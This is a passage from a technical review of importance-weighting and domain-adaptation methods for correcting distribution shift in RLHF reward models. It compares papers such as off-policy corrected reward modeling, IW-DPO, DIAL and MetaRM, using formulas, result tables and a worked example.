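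Stopping training early can help. When Byrd and Lipton used weights to correct for a different mix of classes in the test data, accuracy improved at first, but the benefit wore off with further training. An engineer can use importance-weighted validation to choose when to stop. Reward models for language models often get little training anyway. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained theirs for a single pass through the labels, so weights could still have had an effect.

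Another option is to remove labels instead of giving them less weight. Byrd and Lipton found that this did change a network's predictions, and they suggest it for large training sets. For the cup, matching the policy's visits would leave only 83 of the 1,000 labels: all 50 from region C, 25 from B, and 8 from A. Repeating the labels from region C wouldn't help a network that already fits them, because the copies add no new points.

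To check whether the weights affect the reward model, an engineer can train it with and without them, using several random seeds for each, and compare the predictions on the policy's states. This requires no new labels. If the weighted and unweighted models disagree no more often than models that differ only in their seed, the weights have had no visible effect.

### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

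Ackermann and colleagues applied density-ratio weights to the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model trains to get high scores from the reward model. As training continues, the scores often keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Ackermann and colleagues treat this as covariate shift under misspecification.

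The reward model assigns a score R to a response a to a prompt s, and its loss on a labeled pair is

−log σ(R(s, a_w) − R(s, a_l))

Here a_w is the preferred response, a_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. θ° denotes the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the initial policy, and θ* denotes those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy. More labels on the initial policy's pairs bring the reward model closer to θ°, but θ* fits the current policy's pairs best, so the policy's updates follow the wrong scores even with unlimited labels. This argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both policies.

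The weight for a pair is the product of its two response ratios:

w = [π(a_w|s) · π(a_l|s)] / [π₁(a_w|s) · π₁(a_l|s)]

The initial policy is π₁ and the current one is π. The probabilities of the prompt and of the human's choice cancel in the weight because they are the same under both policies. A language model normally gives every response some probability, so the weight is finite, though it can be very large.

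For exact weights no larger than W, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the weighted reward model exceeds the best possible by at most

4W · 𝔯 + W · C · √(2 log(2/δ) / N)

N is the number of labeled pairs, C is the largest possible loss on a pair, and 𝔯 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of this kind can fit random noise. The bound goes to zero as N grows, but a large W makes it useless. With the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments, the second term alone exceeds C at 95% confidence once W reaches about 195. If every token in a pair of 106-token responses were 5% more likely under the current policy, the pair's weight would be about 31,000.

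The training loop has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on pairs from the initial policy, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Train the policy on its scores for 100,000 responses, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy.
3. Compute the weights for the updated policy and retrain the reward model on the original pairs.
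4. Make the updated policy the new reference, reset PPO's value function and optimizer, and return to step 2.

Moving the reference makes sense if the new reward model is most accurate near the updated policy. The loop needs no new labels.

In the first test, a toy problem, each action was a point on a plane and the reward was a wavy function of its position. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it couldn't represent the whole function. With unflattened weights and retraining after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse.

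The main experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. A larger reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled the pairs and judged the results in place of a human. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

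| Task and language model | PPO | DPO | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
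| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9B experiments used GRPO, a related algorithm, in place of PPO. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds, while the other rows come from single runs. Three rounds did better than PPO every time, though by only 3 or 4 points on the chatbot task. In a separate test with the commercial model GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three rounds.

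### What the weights contributed

These results show that the whole procedure works better than PPO. They are much weaker evidence that the weighting helps, because the language-model experiments used nearly equal weights. Ackermann and colleagues raised each ratio to the power 0.001, which on its own turns a log ratio of 100 into a weight of exp(0.1), or about 1.1.

The main experiments also used a relative ratio, which can't exceed 10, so no weight could be higher than 10^0.001 ≈ 1.0023. Weights could fall a little further below 1, since a log ratio of −100 gives a weight of about 0.90. Halving the weight of a pair of 106-token responses would require the updated policy to make each token about 26 times less likely, on average.

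If the weights were spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.0023, the ESS would be 99.9% of the labels. In the cup example, raising the weights to the power of 0.001 would increase region C's share of the total weight from 5% to 5.02%, when the correct share is 60%. A reward model trained with such weights should be nearly the same as one trained without them. The error bound doesn't apply here either, because it assumes exact weights.

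The paper includes a single-seed ablation, which adds parts of the method to PPO separately. It used Pythia 1B and the summarization task.

| Method | Reward model | Reference policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | Initial | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | Original | Initial | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new reference | Original | Updated | 67.5% |
| Corrected, two rounds | Retrained with weights | Updated | 68.6% |
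| Corrected, three rounds | Retrained with weights | Updated | 71.7% |

Changing only the reference policy gained 7.9 points, compared with total gains of 9.0 for two rounds and 12.1 for three. The 1.1-point difference from the two-round total is well within the variation between seeds. Loosening the original penalty also improved PPO, but by less than the full method did.

No run retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the effect of the weights can't be separated from the effect of retraining. Even with the same labels, a retrained network can make different mistakes from the first one, and a policy that has learned to exploit the first network's mistakes may no longer benefit from them. Combining resets with a new reference could also explain part of the difference.

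Varying the exponent is the closest thing to a test of the weights. With two rounds on a variant of Pythia 1B, the win rate was 74.3% at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. An exponent of 0.03 turns a log ratio of −100 into a weight of 0.05, so these settings differ greatly in how much they correct. If the weights were responsible for most of the gain, we would expect the win rate to show some trend as the exponent changes. The results show no clear trend, but each comes from a single run.

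Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 0.001 roughly amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, because the chatbot responses have 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens requires an exponent of 1/106 ≈ 0.0094, and one over both responses in a pair requires 1/212 ≈ 0.0047. An exponent of 0.001 would give the geometric mean over about 1,000 tokens. Of the values they tried, 0.01 is the closest to a geometric mean for one response, and it performed as well as 0.001.

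The toy problem remains the paper's best evidence for the weights themselves. It had two dimensions and a reward model that was deliberately too small, a setting where theory predicts weighting will help.

### Importance-weighted preference training

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) had to estimate their ratios, whereas Ackermann and colleagues could compute theirs exactly. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* studies what happens when a language model's users differ from the people who supplied its training preferences. Its method, IW-DPO, weights each preference pair in DPO's loss. It needs a small set of labeled pairs from the new users, which lets it correct for changes in the labels as well as in the prompts and responses. Weights based only on states can't correct for changes in the labels.

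IW-DPO reduces each pair to one or two numbers so that it doesn't have to estimate a density ratio on text. It uses either the DPO loss on the pair or the implicit rewards of its two responses. An implicit reward is proportional to the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the model and its probability under a reference model. IW-DPO then estimates how much more common each value is among the new users' pairs than among the training pairs.

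Using the loss as the compressed feature merges only pairs with the same loss, so the discarded information can't bias the weighted average loss if the weights are exact. The training updates can still be wrong, because pairs with the same loss can have different gradients. The losses also change as the model learns, so the weights have to change too.

A poster by Lodkaew and colleagues describes three tests:

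- Some training responses were helpful but harmful, while the new users wanted helpful and harmless ones.
- The training data mixed science fiction with science, and the new users asked only about science.
- The training labels mixed American and Indian cultural preferences, and the new users were Indian.

The overall win rate was about 4% higher than with ordinary DPO, and the gains were smallest on cultural preferences. Performance fell as the shift became more severe, and the choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference. In each test, part of the training data matched what the new users wanted, so the experiments had the overlap that weighting requires.

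*WPO* (2024) uses a simpler weight, based on the current policy's probability for each response instead of a ratio. Raw probabilities vary a lot even among responses the policy itself produced, so the method adjusts them token by token to make the weights of those responses more equal. Ackermann and colleagues point out that such weights are correct only if the policy that produced the data gave every response the same probability. They describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO, but in their main comparison its win rate was higher than DPO's in three of six cases and lower in the other three.

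### Weighting toward candidate policies

The reward models that Malmir and colleagues trained to predict clicks on advertisements are a more direct test of estimated ratios. Weighting helped these models, perhaps partly because clicks are noisy. Nearly identical records often have different outcomes, and a network can't easily fit them all.

Capping the weights at 10, 20 or 100 gave almost the same errors at every level of overlap. A cap of 1, which prevents any record from counting more than usual, did about as well as no weighting when overlap was low.

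Malmir and colleagues also used the ratios after training, in a doubly robust estimate of each policy's value:

V̂ = average predicted reward under the policy + average of w · (actual reward − predicted reward)

The second average is over logged records and corrects the reward model's bias. For the cup, if the reward model's only errors are failures that it scores as successes, its scores overstate the policy's success rate by 27.5 percentage points. With exact weights, the correction subtracts 27.5 points on average, with a standard error of 5.3 points.

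The table gives the share of trials in which each method chose the best policy, and the average error in the estimated click rates.

| Where the weights enter | Simulation, low overlap: correct choice | Error | Real traffic: correct choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67% | 7.2% | 36% | 14.1% |
| Training | 81% | 2.65% | 40% | 11.6% |
| Correction | 82% | 2.64% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Both | 90% | 1.71% | 44% | 2.0% |

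In the simulation, using the weights in the correction helped about as much as using them in training. On real traffic, the correction reduced the error in the click rates far more than weighted training did. An engineer who only wants to know a policy's average performance may therefore get most of the benefit without retraining the reward model. But a policy learns from the scores of individual states, and the correction doesn't make those more accurate.

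Malmir and colleagues bound the error in a policy's estimated value by the sum of three terms: the reward model's error where the logs cover the policy's choices, the share of the policy's choices that the logs barely cover, and sampling error. With six candidates and 20,000 evaluation records, the sampling term is only about 0.012 at 95% confidence, for rewards between 0 and 1.

More data doesn't reduce the share of choices that the logs barely cover, which averaged 43% at low overlap and 12% at high overlap. Malmir and colleagues propose that, when the other errors are negligible, the offline choice can be trusted if twice the largest such share is below an acceptable loss in reward. Doubling even a 12% share gives 0.24, far above the average loss of 0.0014 from choosing the wrong policy at low overlap. Under this rule, nearly every decision would therefore need a live test.

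### Adapting without ratios

Some methods use the policy's unlabeled states without estimating a density ratio. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model whose internal features look the same on labeled and unlabeled text. One part of the network, the critic, is trained to separate the two sets of features, and the rest is trained to make them indistinguishable while still predicting the labeled preferences. This method, DIAL, can work even when the labeled and unlabeled text do not overlap, such as when one is in English and the other in Korean.

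DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the preference labels were in English and the target languages were Korean, Thai and Chinese. When the labels covered short fragments of arguments and the target was full student essays, the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.508 to 0.556, compared with 0.855 for a model trained on labeled essays.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during RLHF, adapting the reward model to the policy's new responses after every epoch. The policy had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions that sounded harmful. It improved faster and did better on held-out questions than a policy trained with a fixed reward model. They didn't compare DIAL with a weighted reward model.

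Making the features match can do harm when the success rate differs between the labeled states and the policy's states. Suppose region A contains no successes, while B and C keep their earlier success rates of 20% and 80%. Then 9% of the labeled states are successes, compared with 54% of the policy's. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both sets, the reward model would predict success equally often in both, so its error rates on the two sets would add up to at least 45%. With an error of 8% on the labeled states, its error on the policy's states would be at least 37%, worse than the 27.5% it had without adaptation.

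The problem is smaller for preference pairs, which always contain one preferred and one rejected response. But Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that their method can still match the wrong features. In their example, a model meant to pick the odd item out could match fruit in one dataset with vegetables in the other and still predict the labels well.

A reward model sometimes gives all of a trained policy's responses similar scores. In MetaRM, Dou and colleagues use the policy's responses differently, to try to spread these scores out. Before each update, they temporarily change the reward model's parameters to increase the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. They compute the gradient of the preference loss at these temporary parameters, then apply it to the original ones. By their analysis, the reward model then learns more from labeled pairs whose updates also help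 separate the scores of the policy's responses.

MetaRM was tested on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 and people as judges. On the helpfulness task, GPT-4 preferred the MetaRM-trained model's responses to the starting model's 39% of the time after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four. On summarization, the rate peaked at 78% in the fourth round. Against ordinary PPO, MetaRM won 65% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 5%, but these comparisons used MetaRM's best round, which favors it.

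Larger differences between scores are useful only if the order is right. MetaRM's temporary step uses no information about which of the policy's responses is better, so it could widen the gap between scores that are in the wrong order. For a robot that nearly always succeeds, the correct scores would be almost equal, and spreading them out would add errors.

A more cautious approach is to train for the worst case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of DPO that guard against a range of possible shifts in preferences. They avoid estimating the shift that actually occurred, but they also don't use the information about it in the policy's recorded states.

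### How often to re-estimate

The methods above differ widely in how often they update. Malmir and colleagues estimate the ratios once for a fixed set of candidates, Wu and Choudhury adapt after every epoch, and Ackermann and colleagues retrain after 100,000 responses.

Dynamic importance weighting (DIW), which inspired IW-DPO, re-estimates the weights throughout training. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) explains that DIW resolves a circular dependency, in which good weights require a trained model's features and training the model requires good weights. According to *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024), older estimators such as KMM and KLIEP work much less well in deep learning, and DIW overcomes this by alternating between estimating the weights and training on them.

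Suppose the policy in the cup example changes after the engineer has estimated the weights, and now spends 5%, 20% and 75% of its time in regions A, B and C. With the old weights, the estimate of the reward model's error is still 27.5%, but the true error is now 32.25%. The difference of 4.75 points is slightly smaller than the standard error of the plain weighted estimate from 1,000 labels, so a change this small hardly justifies retraining.

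The ESS of the ratio between the two versions of the policy, computed on the older version's states, is 91%. Computing it requires no labels, so an engineer could track it and retrain the reward model when it drops below a threshold. Li and colleagues collect fresh samples when the ESS falls below 50%. That threshold is a possible starting point, though nobody appears to have tested it for reward models.

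Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining less often gave better final results. This is probably due more to PPO than to the weights, because each retraining reset the value function, which was then inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 responses. More frequent retraining gave better results early on, so it might suit a short training run.

Computing time also limits how often the reward model can be retrained. With eight GPUs, each round took 169 minutes of PPO, about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 to retrain the reward model. Retraining four times as often would have taken longer than the policy training. Recomputing the weights alone is much faster, so an engineer can check them often and retrain only when they have changed enough to matter.

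Retraining the reward model too narrowly for the latest policy can increase its error elsewhere. The small reward model halved its error in region C by doubling its error in region A. If it now overrates some failures in region A, the policy may learn to return there, and the next set of weights would then favor region A over region C. This is less likely if the target includes states from several recent policies, or if a penalty keeps the policy near the states the current weights were estimated for.
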